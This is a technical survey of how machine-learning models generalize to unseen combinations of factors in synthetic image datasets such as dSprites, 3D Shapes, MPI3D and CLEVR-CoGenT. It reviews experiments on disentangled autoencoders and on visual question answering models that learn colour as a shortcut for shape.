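# Generalization to unseen combinations of factors in controlled synthetic datasets

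## Datasets in which every cause of an image is known

Generalization to unseen combinations of factors is a machine-learning model's ability to handle combinations of familiar properties that were absent from its training data. For a model trained only on yellow circles and green triangles, a green circle is such a combination. Researchers mostly study this ability on artificial images generated from a short list of properties, such as shape, colour, size and position. They withhold some combinations during training and then test the model on them.

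In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They inferred that minds build thoughts out of reusable parts, and concluded that the mind is not a neural network of the kind then being discussed. About three decades later, some researchers hoped that neural networks would gain the same ability if they were trained to store each property of an image separately. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this idea in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021).

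### Why toy images

Natural photographs are poorly suited to testing generalization to unseen combinations. To hide a combination, an experimenter must know which combinations the training data contain, and that requires a record of every relevant property of every picture, including its objects, background and textures. No such record exists for ordinary photographs, so *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) tests only on images whose underlying properties are all recorded. Large image generators add a further difficulty because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, point out that a benchmark score for such a system may reflect either generalization or retrieval, with no way to tell which. For example, a generator that draws a purple giraffe on request may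 have combined purple with giraffe for the first time, or its training data may have included a children's book with a purple giraffe in it.

The causes of a synthetic image are all known, because the program that draws it starts from a list of them. A *factor* is one independently adjustable property used to make an image, such as shape, hue or horizontal position (some papers say "concept" or "factor of variation"). The *factor grid* is the set of all combinations of factor values, like a table with one axis per factor and one cell per combination.

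### Four datasets

The simplest of the datasets in regular use is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published to test whether models separate factors without supervision. Each image is 64 pixels square and shows one white shape on a black background. The dataset contains every combination of its factor values exactly once. A square rotated by 90 degrees looks identical to an unrotated one, so no model can always recover the orientation from the image.

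*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) likewise supplies every combination once, but in colour. Each image shows a single object in a room, and "orientation" means the angle from which the viewer sees the scene. The floor, wall and object each have their own hue and occupy roughly separate parts of the image, which makes the dataset easier than its three-dimensional look suggests. In dSprites, by contrast, the figure's shape, size, orientation and position together determine which pixels are white. Factors that jointly determine the same pixels are *interacting factors*. Differences in whether the held-out combination involved such factors explain much of the disagreement between later experiments.

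Both of those datasets are computer renderings, whereas MPI3D, introduced in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal et al., 2019), also includes photographs. The team built a closed rig with three cameras at different heights, a turntable that changes the background colour, and a robot arm carrying a 3D-printed object at its tip. Two joints each move the arm through 180 degrees in 40 steps, and the team photographed all combinations. They also rendered the whole set in two styles, one almost indistinguishable by eye from the photographs and one deliberately simplified. If a model fails on the photographs, an experimenter can test it on the renderings to check whether the camera is the cause. A smaller photographed version, with 460,800 images, uses real-world objects in four shapes and four colours and is described on Hugging Face, a site for sharing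 datasets and models.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) tests systems that answer questions about pictures. Each rendered scene contains three to ten objects and comes with questions such as how many things are either small cylinders or metal. A program picks the objects, their properties and their positions at random, so CLEVR, unlike the other three datasets, is a sample and not a full grid. A full grid would hardly be possible. The four listed properties (shape, size, material and colour) allow 96 kinds of object, and even scenes of three objects permit 152,096 different sets, ignoring position, which is more than the number of images in the dataset. Like the other three, CLEVR records the properties and position of every object in every scene, so an experimenter can regenerate the data under a rule such as "no red cubes".

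| Dataset | Factors, with number of values | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 | rendered |
| 3D Shapes | floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 | rendered |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 per version | one version photographed, two rendered |
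| CLEVR | for each object: shape (3), size (2), material (2), colour (8), and a free position | 100,000 | rendered |

For the first three rows, multiplying the numbers in brackets gives the number of images.

### Three ways to hide part of a grid

The table shows an example grid of three shapes and four positions, numbered from left to right. It marks the cells that each of three tests removes from training. A dash means that the cell stays in training in all three tests.

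| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | – | interpolation | composition | composition, extrapolation |
| Ellipse | – | interpolation | – | extrapolation |
| Heart | – | interpolation | – | extrapolation |

In the *composition* test, the training set has no squares at positions 3 or 4. It does include squares at positions 1 and 2, and ellipses and hearts at every position. Each hidden cell is a *held-out combination*, which is a cell absent from training although each of its values appears in other training cells. Composition means handling such a cell correctly, and many papers call it compositional or combinatorial generalization. *Complexity Induction* (2026) runs an experiment of the same size, crossing three shapes with four colours and training on ten of the twelve cells. In one of its two set-ups, the hidden cells are the red circle and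 the yellow triangle.

*Interpolation* means handling a value that was not in training but lies between trained values. To test it, the experimenter removes position 2 for all shapes and keeps positions 1 and 3. *Extrapolation* means handling a value beyond every trained value, so the experimenter removes position 4 for all shapes. Sethi and colleagues train on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, so a request for radius 12.5 requires interpolation and a request for radius 25 requires extrapolation. Neither test makes sense for shape, because shapes such as squares and hearts have no agreed order. For this reason, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) leave shape out of their splits in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*.

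With more than two factors, experimenters can vary how much they hide when testing composition. They can hide a small set of combinations in which every factor is specified, which Montero and colleagues call "recombination-to-element", or fix only two factors and hide every image that matches them, which they call "recombination-to-range". For example, a recombination-to-range test on 3D Shapes might hide all spheres of one hue, whatever the floor, wall, size and viewing angle. This removes only 12,000 of the 480,000 images, or 2.5 per cent, but leaves no near-identical images in the training set. When only a small set of combinations is hidden, the training set still contains the same sphere in the same hue seen from a slightly different angle, and a model may succeed by relying on that resemblance.

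*Coverage* therefore has to include both the share of cells that appear in training and their arrangement. Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Combinatorial Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, hide half of a grid in a checkerboard pattern, so that every test image has training images that differ from it in only one factor. On the grid of twelve, a checkerboard hides six cells and leaves all seven factor values in training. Removing positions 3 and 4 also hides six cells, but it leaves no training images with the object in the right half of the picture.

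Terminology varies considerably between papers. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition, and distinguishes new combinations of features within an object from new combinations of objects within a scene. Of the four datasets, only CLEVR has scenes that can be used to test new combinations of objects. Montero and colleagues also use "interpolation" loosely, for any success that depends on overall similarity to training images, while the narrower sense defined above covers only a missing value between trained ones.

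### The formal setting

Schott and colleagues write an image as *x* = *g*(*y*), where *y* is the list of factor values, *g* is the process that turns the list into a picture (a renderer, or a robot rig with a camera), and *x* is the resulting grid of pixels. The training and test values of *y* come from probability distributions with disjoint supports, so no list of values can occur in both. The function *g* is the same in training and testing.

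That last condition distinguishes these tests from the more common kind in which researchers add blur, noise or snow to the test images. Here the lighting, the renderer and the list of factors stay the same, and only the choice of cells changes. In principle, a model could therefore pass all three tests by learning the inverse of *g*, from pixels to factor values, over the whole grid. A model that fails has learned a function that matches this inverse on the training cells but differs from it elsewhere.

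The argument requires *g* to give different pictures for different lists, but a square in dSprites looks the same after a 90-degree turn. Schott and colleagues repeated their experiments with rotations restricted to less than 90 degrees and found that this ambiguity explained the errors on randomly chosen test images, but not the large drops in performance on the hidden parts of the grid.

### Why full coverage is out of reach

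Hidden cells matter because training on every cell, though possible for dSprites, quickly becomes impractical as factors are added. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values the factors can take. Suppose each factor has ten values and the training set has one million images, all different. With six factors, the images cover the whole grid. With seven they cover 10 per cent of it, with eight 1 per cent, and with ten, when the grid has ten billion cells, 0.01 per cent.

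Ten factors with ten values each have only 100 separate values between them, and each value appears in about 100,000 of a million random images. There are 4,500 possible pairs of values from different factors, and each pair appears in roughly 10,000 images. A model trained on these images can therefore see every value and every pair many times, while 99.99 per cent of the full combinations are new to it. Ordinary scenes have far more than ten things that can vary. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that any useful model of such data has to cope with combinations absent from its training set. Schott and colleagues add that a model that had learned how each factor works should need far less data than one that relies on having seen most combinations.

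### Encoders, decoders and separate variables

These tests evaluate two kinds of model component. An *encoder* turns an image into internal numbers, much like running *g* backwards, and a *decoder* turns such numbers into an image, much like *g* itself. Many of the early experiments join the two into an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it from them. Training an autoencoder requires no labels, because its output is compared with the original image.

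The training process determines what the internal numbers mean. In a *disentangled representation*, each factor has its own variable, such as one number for horizontal position and another for size. An entangled representation mixes the factors, so moving the square a little to the right changes many numbers at once. Disentanglement is attractive for composition because a square on the right needs only the familiar "square" setting in one variable and the familiar "right" setting in another. But the decoder must still be able to draw the two settings together, and separate variables do not guarantee that. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) reviews this work and finds the link between disentanglement and composition still unclear.

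Researchers can measure disentanglement because they know the true factors. One widely used score, from Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, starts by predicting each factor from the internal variables with a regression. The size of each regression weight shows how much a variable contributes to predicting a factor. *Supplementary Material for Lost in Latent Space* defines a variable's score as 1 minus the entropy of its weights, after each weight is divided by their sum. The logarithm's base is the number of factors, so an even spread has entropy 1. With two factors, a variable used only to predict position scores 1, one with equal weights for shape and position scores 0, and one with a 90 to 10 split scores about 0.53. The overall score is an average in which variables with larger weights count for more.

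### Scoring the answers

For encoders that must report the factor values, Schott and colleagues use the *R² score*. For each factor it is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error on the test images) / (variance of the factor over the full dataset).

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is generally no better than always guessing the average, and negative scores are worse. In the extrapolation test on the small grid, for example, the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an average of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, and all the test images show position 4. A model that always predicts 3, the nearest position in its training data, has a squared error of 1 and scores 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. A model that always predicts 3.5 scores 0.8. A model that always predicts 2.5 has a squared error of 2.25 and scores −0.8.

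Guessing the average therefore scores well below zero on this test, because the variance comes from the full dataset while the test images all sit at one end of it. Using the variance of the test images alone wouldn't work, because it is zero here and the formula would divide by it. Schott and colleagues draw negative scores as 0 in their charts, so a bar of zero height can represent a model that does much worse than guessing the average.

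Decoders need a different measure, usually a pixel-by-pixel comparison between the generated image and the true one. Montero and colleagues found that a score averaged over pixels can be good even when the shape is plainly wrong, and they print the generated images alongside the scores.

### Hidden combinations and shortcuts

Johnson and colleagues named CLEVR partly after Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about.

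Combinations hidden during training can expose shortcuts, because training accuracy can't distinguish between two factors that always vary together. Suppose the only shapes are squares and hearts, with all training squares at positions 1 and 2 on the left and all training hearts at positions 3 and 4 on the right. One model classifies shapes by their outline. Another ignores the outline and answers "square" for anything on the left and "heart" for anything on the right. Both classify every training image correctly, and adding more images of the same combinations would not separate them. The first model also correctly classifies the four missing combinations, which are hearts on the left and squares on the right, while the second gets them all wrong.

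When the two factors coincide completely, this is arguably unfair to the second model, since nothing in its training data settled whether the word "square" referred to an outline or to a place. The objection is much weaker for the composition test in the earlier table, where ellipses and hearts occur at all four positions. There the best rule based on position alone gets only 40 per cent of the training cells right, so the model has to use outlines. It can still learn an exception, "go by the outline, but nothing on the right is a square", because no training image contradicts it. The factors are independent of each other, but the experimenter's choice of cells created a correlation between them, much as photographers' habits do in natural data.

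However, a model can fail on a hidden cell without using a shortcut. An encoder may fail because it relies on position, but a decoder that cannot draw a square on the right may never have been trained to draw corners there. Distinguishing these explanations requires further experiments that control which factor the model must predict and which cells are in its training data.

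## Questions about objects with swapped colours in CLEVR

Along with CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues published the Compositional Generalization Test (CLEVR-CoGenT), in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between two conditions. In condition A, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, the two shapes swap palettes. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both conditions. A model trains only on condition A, then answers questions about scenes from both.

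Three shapes and eight colours give 24 combinations, of which condition A contains 16 and the other eight are held out. Size, material and position vary freely, but the training images contain no red cubes of any size or material. The training set has 70,000 images and 699,960 questions, according to *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018).

The best of the original baselines combined an image network with a network that processes the question, and used "attention" to give more weight to the relevant parts of the picture. When Johnson and colleagues tested it on the colour of cubes and cylinders, it was right 85 per cent of the time in condition A and 51 per cent in condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed. On the material of cubes and cylinders, its accuracy fell only from 90 to 81 per cent, and that of the other baselines did not fall. That makes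 sense, because condition A includes metal cubes and red metal objects, and lacks only red cubes.

The drop in accuracy on colour questions is probably not a problem of perception, since a red cube is not hard to see. Models may instead be relying on a pattern in condition A, where the word "cube" in a question rules out half the possible colours. Using this pattern improves accuracy in training, but in condition B it always excludes the correct answer.

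### Scores from 2017 to 2021

Later researchers mostly tried to build better reasoning into the model. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) uses one network to turn the question into a short program, such as "find the red things, keep the cubes, count them", then runs the program on the image with a small neural network for each step. *FiLM* (2017) uses the question to rescale and shift the features inside an image network, without a program. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, went back to programs but made most steps output a map of the relevant image regions, which a person can inspect.

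*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) separates vision from reasoning most fully (VQA stands for visual question answering). Its vision part lists every object with its properties, and hand-written code then runs the program on the list. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) follows the grammatical structure of the question. *MDETR* (2021) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, to locate the objects a question mentions.

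The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The last two columns give the scores after a short second round of training on condition B.

| System | Source | A | B | A, after training on B | B, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues | 55.2 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| Image and question | Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues | 63.7 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
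| Image and question, with attention | Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Learned programs | Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| Rescaled image features | *FiLM* | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| Programs with visible maps | Mascharka and colleagues | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Object list and hand-written code | *Neural-Symbolic VQA* | 99.8 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 98.9 |
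| Grammatical structure | *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* | 97.35 | 83.50 | – | – |
| Transformer that locates objects | *MDETR* | 99.8 | 76.7 | – | – |

Between the attention baseline of 2017 and MDETR in 2021, accuracy rose by almost 20 points on condition A and by 8 on condition B. The system with hand-written reasoning ties for the best score on A but scores lower on B than the attention baseline, so better reasoning did not solve the problem of swapped colours.

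Even the model that never sees the image loses 4.3 points, and this loss must come from differences between the two conditions in how answers relate to questions. Such differences may also explain some of the other models' losses, though probably not most of them.

### How colour can stand in for shape

MDETR's 76.7 per cent on condition B is an average over all question types, and many CLEVR questions don't depend on telling a cube from a cylinder. On questions that ask for an object's shape, *MDETR* reports 99.98 per cent in condition A and 34.68 per cent in condition B.

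A model would get almost exactly these numbers if it recognised spheres and guessed the other shapes from colour, calling them cubes when they are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders otherwise. If the three shapes are equally common, this rule is always right in condition A but only about 33 per cent right in condition B, where it identifies every sphere and gets every cube and cylinder wrong. A model that used colour alone would be right about 67 per cent of the time in condition A, because a grey object, for example, is a cube two times out of three and a sphere otherwise.

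MDETR's score of 33 per cent could also come from random guessing among three shapes. The analysis by Mascharka and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a model uses colour to identify shape. Their model identified an object's shape with probability 0.90 when the object was coloured as in condition A, but 0.22, worse than guessing, when it was coloured as in condition B. When asked to mark the cubes in one scene, the model marked the grey and blue ones, missed a cyan one, and put some weight on a brown cylinder.

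Colour recognition in the same model held up much better, with a probability of 0.91 in condition A and 0.84 in condition B. When asked for brown objects, the model found a brown cylinder, although it had only ever seen brown cubes and spheres. The design of the test helps to explain the difference. Among cubes and cylinders, an object's colour determines its shape, but its shape only narrows its colour to four options. A strong model gains nothing from that narrowing because it can read the colour off the image, though the weaker 2016 baseline apparently did benefit.

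Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues suggest that a model that never sees red cubes need not learn that "red" refers to colour and not shape. That is slightly too strong, because condition A has red spheres, and a model that treated "red" as meaning "cylinder" would answer questions about them incorrectly. The argument works better for "cube", which a model can treat as meaning "grey, blue, brown or yellow, and not a sphere" without making any mistakes in training.

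### A little training on condition B

Several of these teams also trained their models further on a small amount of data from condition B, typically 3,000 images with 30,000 questions, and accuracy on B rose quickly. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues attribute this to their model's compositional structure, which they believe lets it learn new meanings for words such as "red" from little data.

The scores on condition A make this hard to accept. Their model fell from 96.6 to 76.1 per cent there, and FiLM fell from 98.3 to 80.8. If the extra training had taught the models to judge shape by outline, they should still have recognised grey cubes. The clearest case is *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, where the score on A fell from 99.8 to 64.9 while the score on B rose from 63.9 to 98.9. This second round of training used 1,000 images and changed only the network that recognises object properties, so the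 loss on A must have arisen there. Most likely the network replaced "grey means cube" with "grey means cylinder" and still used colour to judge shape.

Another possible explanation is that neural networks often lose earlier skills when they train on new data. *FiLM* describes its own drop as this "catastrophic forgetting". Forgetting could explain some loss on A without any shortcut, but it gives no reason to expect such a neat reversal.

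The model from Mascharka and colleagues is an exception, scoring 96.9 per cent on A and 96.3 on B after the extra training. Its probability of identifying a shape went to 0.77 for the colours of A and 0.81 for those of B, so it no longer strongly favoured either set. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* also reports high scores on both conditions, 99.6 per cent on A and 99.0 on B, after training on a mix of 4,000 images from A and 1,000 from B. Once training includes images from B, however, the data cover all 24 cells, so a high score on B is no longer evidence of composition.

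### Systems that do well on condition B

Some systems scored well on B without training on it, but in each case the designers had supplied some of the separation between shape and colour. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* does this most directly, by training a separate shape recogniser on greyscale images, which raises accuracy on B from 63.9 to 98.4 per cent. This confirms that colour was the shortcut and shows that the images of condition A contain enough information to learn shape properly. However, the fix requires knowing in advance which factor will mislead the model and being able to remove it.

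*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) reports 98.8 per cent accuracy on condition A and 98.9 per cent on condition B. It uses a separate neural "operator" for each kind of property, such as colour or shape, to map an object into a space for that property. For this test, the operators were already trained and stayed frozen while the model learned individual concepts, such as "red" and "cube", from condition A. When the same system learned from condition A without the pretrained operators, it too classified shapes by colour, so the separation of colour from shape came from the earlier training.

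Another approach is to create the missing combinations. *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022) turns each image into a sequence of discrete codes and uses statistics to match the codes to words. It then swaps pairs of words of the same type, such as "red" and "yellow", in the question and swaps the corresponding codes in the image, so a yellow cube becomes, roughly, a red one. Accuracy on B rose from 73.3 to 85.9 per cent. The largest gain was on questions that ask for a property of an object, from 64.4 to 85.2. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 80.1 on counting questions and from 85.7 to 91.1 on questions about whether something exists. The model generalizes better partly because its training data now contain approximations of the missing combinations.

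The least intrusive method needs no retraining. To answer "How many cyan cubes are there?", *FiLM* takes the network settings for the same question about cyan spheres, adds those for brown cubes and subtracts those for brown spheres. A parser chooses the three questions. The method applies to only a third of the questions in condition B. It raises accuracy on those questions from 71.5 to 80.7 per cent and overall accuracy from 75.6 to 78.8 per cent. Later papers often quote 78.8 as FiLM's score. The trained network evidently contained some separate information about colour and shape that it did not use when given the question directly.

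### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CoGenT, mainly to compare training methods for fairly small models. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.2 per cent on A and 88.2 on B. During training, its method replaces some of the internal vectors for objects and words with vectors from another example, and requires the model's output to shift by a matching amount. The paper presents 88.2 as the best result on B, but its comparison includes the unmodified version of *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, at 63.9, and leaves out the greyscale version, at 98.4. Unlike the greyscale version, the new method does not need to be told which factor to ignore, so its result is in one respect more impressive.

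The same comparison includes LXMERT, an older model pretrained on photographs and text, which scores 86.7 on B. Pretraining complicates the test because a model may have been exposed to red boxes and grey tins before training on condition A. For the same reason, the original CoGenT reveals little about today's large general-purpose models, whose training data certainly include red cubes.

In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues raise two further objections to CoGenT. It has only one training set, and it removes the hidden combinations from the images but not from the questions, so a training question may ask whether there are any red cubes when the answer is always no. They built a replacement with 29 training sets, each of which removes one pair of properties from both images and questions. For pairs that involve colour,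 LXMERT's accuracy on the missing pair was usually close to its accuracy on familiar ones. For pairs such as rubber and cylinder, where material and shape allow only six combinations, the gap between the two accuracies settled at 7 to 14 points, and more training data did not close it. When the team reduced the number of colour and shape combinations in training, the gap for those pairs grew as well. CoGenT's large drops in accuracy are thus partly due to hiding eight of the 24 colour and shape combinations at once, in a pattern that makes colour a reliable guide to shape.

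Random variation in training can also affect results. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) includes a CLEVR-based test of unseen combinations. ResNet-50, a standard image network, averages 65.46 per cent on this test, with a standard error of 32.73. Three training runs would give these figures if two scored about 98 per cent and the third scored zero. On familiar combinations, the same network scores 99.98 per cent, with almost no variation.

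del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, rebuilt the colour swap as a task of filling in missing words in a description of the scene. They scored only cubes and cylinders, so recognising spheres could not help. With eight colours, accuracy on shape fell by 99 points on the unseen pairings, to almost zero, which rules out guessing. Accuracy on colour fell by 44 points. They suggest that colour suffers less because a model can read it from a single small patch of the image, while shape requires several patches. Adding more images of the same combinations made the result on shape slightly worse. Raising the number of colours from eight to 216 improved it by up to 89 points, and a model trained with 216 colours on a quarter of the data still far outperformed the eight-colour model trained on all of it.

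## Squares never shown on the right of the image in dSprites

An autoencoder only has to reproduce the image it receives, whereas the models tested on CLEVR-CoGenT have to answer questions. Leaving combinations out of its training therefore tests more directly whether it can put familiar parts together. In 2021, Montero and colleagues at the University of Bristol used autoencoders to test whether disentangled representations lead to compositional generalization.

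### Three tests on two datasets

For the recombination-to-element test on dSprites, the team divided each of the five factors into three bins, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cells. The only cell removed from training contained ellipses in the bottom right corner, within one range of sizes and one range of orientations.

The recombination-to-range test removed every square with a horizontal position above 0.5, on a scale from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. This removed about 123,000 images, a sixth of the dataset. One variant removed large squares, and another removed squares rotated by more than 90 degrees. The paper reports very similar results for all three. The result for rotated squares is puzzling because squares are symmetric, so the training set still contained near-copies of every removed image.

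For extrapolation, the team removed all shapes beyond a horizontal cut-off, set at four values between 0.16 and 0.75. It followed the same plan on 3D Shapes, removing first one narrow group of cylinders, then all pill-shaped objects with hues from cyan to magenta, and finally all floors with those hues.

Most of the models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). The encoder of a VAE gives each internal variable a small range of values instead of a single number, and training penalises ranges that are far from a standard bell curve. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, here 8 or 12, which tends to push each factor into its own variable. FactorVAE adds a penalty on statistical dependence between the variables. The team trained every model three times and reported the most disentangled run. None of the trained models separated the factors perfectly, so the team added a decoder with no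 encoder and gave it the true factor values as input.

### What the models drew

Every model passed the recombination-to-element test, regardless of its disentanglement score. The entangled models often reconstructed the held-out ellipses slightly better, because the β-VAE with β = 12 tended to turn small ellipses into circles.

All the models failed the other two tests. When the input showed a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, which is a reasonable way to keep pixel error low when the shape is uncertain. More disentangled models drew a crisp but wrong shape, the one most like a square among the shapes they had trained on at that position. In the extrapolation test, the models drew the figure near the middle of the image, as far right as their training data went.

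On 3D Shapes, the models usually replaced a magenta pill with a combination of shape and hue they had seen in training. They occasionally got a held-out pill right, mostly when it was cyan. Montero and colleagues point out that cyan is close to green, and the models had trained on green pills. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models did worse on magenta, which is just as close to red, and they had trained on red pills too.

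Even the decoder that received true factor values failed to draw squares on the right, although its average pixel error was lower than that of the other models. This result matters most for the claim that disentangling brings composition, because the decoder's input had no entanglement to explain the failure, whereas the trained models' failures could be due to whatever entanglement remained in them.

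Separate variables are therefore not enough for composition. One possible reason is that the decoder in this experiment has separate output weights for each pixel, so training it to draw corners on the left may do little for pixels on the right. However, deeper decoders with convolutions, which apply the same small filters across the image, did no better. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) later traced such failures to layers that mix the separated factors back together.

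The experiment does not establish whether separate variables are necessary. Montero and colleagues suggest that they may be, along with some mechanism that binds the variables together while keeping them independent. They also raise the possibility that a rich enough training set makes separate variables unnecessary.

The models may also have failed because redrawing an image puts little pressure on a network to learn how factors combine. The team therefore designed an image-composition task. The model receives a reference image, a second image and an instruction naming one factor, and must redraw the reference with that factor taken from the second image. For example, it might have to redraw a heart as an ellipse of the same size in the same place. The table gives the error on dSprites, which is based on the likelihood of the correct pixels (lower is better).

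| Test | Disentanglement score | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The task produced well-separated variables, but the pattern of success and failure stayed the same. The extrapolation error is so large partly because drawing a shape in the wrong place makes almost all of its pixels wrong, whereas drawing an ellipse in place of a square leaves most of them right.

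### Whether the encoder or the decoder is at fault

An autoencoder might draw an ellipse in place of a square because the encoder gave the square the wrong internal numbers, or because the decoder drew the wrong picture from the right numbers. The 2021 experiment with true factor values had shown that a decoder can fail by itself. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) investigated whether encoders fail too in *Lost in Latent Space*.

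They returned to the composition task because it can force a very high degree of disentanglement. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the internal codes of the reference and the second image, the model computes the code for its output as

*z* = (1 − *c*) *z*₁ + *c* *z*₂,

where *c* has one entry for each variable. In one version the instruction fixes *c*, with a 1 for the variable to be swapped and 0 for all the others. When the instruction is "shape", the output takes that one variable from the second image and the rest from the reference. If the encoder had stored some information about shape in another variable, it would stay behind in the swap and spoil the picture, so training pushes each factor into its assigned place. In the other version, the network learns to compute *c*. The model must also redraw both input images, so it can serve as an ordinary autoencoder afterwards.

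When each factor has its own variable, the correct code for an unseen combination is known in advance. On a plot with the shape variable on one axis and the position variable on the other, the training images form a grid, with one tight cluster for each pairing. Squares on the right should fall where the row for squares meets the columns for the right half. The encoder scattered them widely, and their average location on the plot shifted towards clusters of familiar combinations. Pills in hues they were not paired with during training shifted in the same way. On MPI3D, where training excluded cylinders at half of the positions of one arm joint, the shift was milder and grew with distance from the trained positions.

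The output images usually had the right position or hue but the wrong shape. Typical errors were drawing an ellipse instead of a square, a sphere instead of a pill, and a pyramid instead of a cylinder. Better disentanglement did not help. Of the two VAEs trained on dSprites, the one with a disentanglement score of almost exactly 1 had a test error of 367, compared with 183 for the one with a score of 0.88.

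The encoder and decoder were trained together, so a poor decoder might have harmed the encoder's training. Two controls make this unlikely. First, Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoders to report the true factor values. The encoders still misplaced the held-out combinations. Second, they trained a full model on all of dSprites, including squares on the right, then froze its decoder and trained a new encoder with it on a dataset without those squares. The frozen decoder could already draw squares on the right, so a correct code would have produced a correct picture, but most of the test pictures were wrong. Together with the 2021 result, this means that either half of an autoencoder can fail even when the other half is as good as the experimenters could make it.

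Excluding squares on the right makes squares rarer in training, so the team rebalanced the data until every shape appeared equally often, but the failures remained. They also tried CascadeVAE, which has a discrete variable suited to factors such as shape. It still replaced the excluded squares with hearts and other shapes, though this is a weaker test because CascadeVAE did not disentangle the factors well.

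A recent paper, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, builds the swap into the network and reuses the composition task, including the hidden squares on the right. It represents an object as a sum Σ *r*ⱼ ⊗ *f*ⱼ, where *r*ⱼ is a vector for a role such as "shape", *f*ⱼ is a vector for what fills it, such as "square", and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The network copies the reference object, subtracts the old filler from the chosen role and adds the new one. A single layer of this kind had a lower error on hidden combinations than a single layer of ordinary attention. But the network takes true factor values as input and outputs factor values, so it never has to recognise or draw a square, the two steps at which the Bristol models failed.

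### Factors that share pixels

Some earlier work had reported that similar models could combine factors in new ways. One could draw a room with a white suitcase, blue walls and a magenta floor, a combination absent from its training data. In 2021, Montero and colleagues suspected that such models succeeded because the tests left very few combinations out of training. In 2022, they proposed that success also depended on whether the factors in the missing combination interact.

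A network can learn to recognize and draw the floor in 3D Shapes independently of the wall, so an unseen combination of their hues requires nothing new from it. In dSprites, shape and position affect the same pixels, and a slight change in either can switch a pixel between black and white. A network therefore has to learn how shape and position combine to handle an unseen pairing, such as a square on the right.

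The team tested this by withholding combinations of factors that do not interact, and the models drew them correctly. On 3D Shapes, the team withheld a range of floor hues paired with a range of wall hues. On MPI3D, they withheld cylinders and spheres in front of a salmon background. The table lists these results with the others. The first five rows come from models that learned *c*, and the last four come from models with a fixed *c* and a different error measure, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

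| Dataset | Hidden combinations | Interacting factors | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | squares on the right | yes | 2.3 | 44.9 |
| 3D Shapes | pills in blue and purple hues | yes | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| 3D Shapes | some floor hues with some wall hues | no | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | cylinders at half of one joint's positions | yes | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| MPI3D | cylinders and spheres on salmon | no | 2.0 | 2.3 |
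| One shape | circles in the middle | yes | 115.9 | 157.8 |
| One shape | circles in the top right corner | yes | 114.0 | 4,313.2 |
| Two shapes | triangles in the middle | yes | 129.8 | 267.7 |
| Two shapes | triangles in the top right corner | yes | 129.5 | 523.6 |

The comparison on 3D Shapes is not entirely clean, because the pill test hid about 10 per cent of the images and the floor-and-wall test only about 6 per cent. For the pill test, the team had also dropped every second colour, which left wider gaps between familiar hues. The comparison on MPI3D is more convincing, because the successful test hid about a sixth of the images in use and the failed test only about an eighth.

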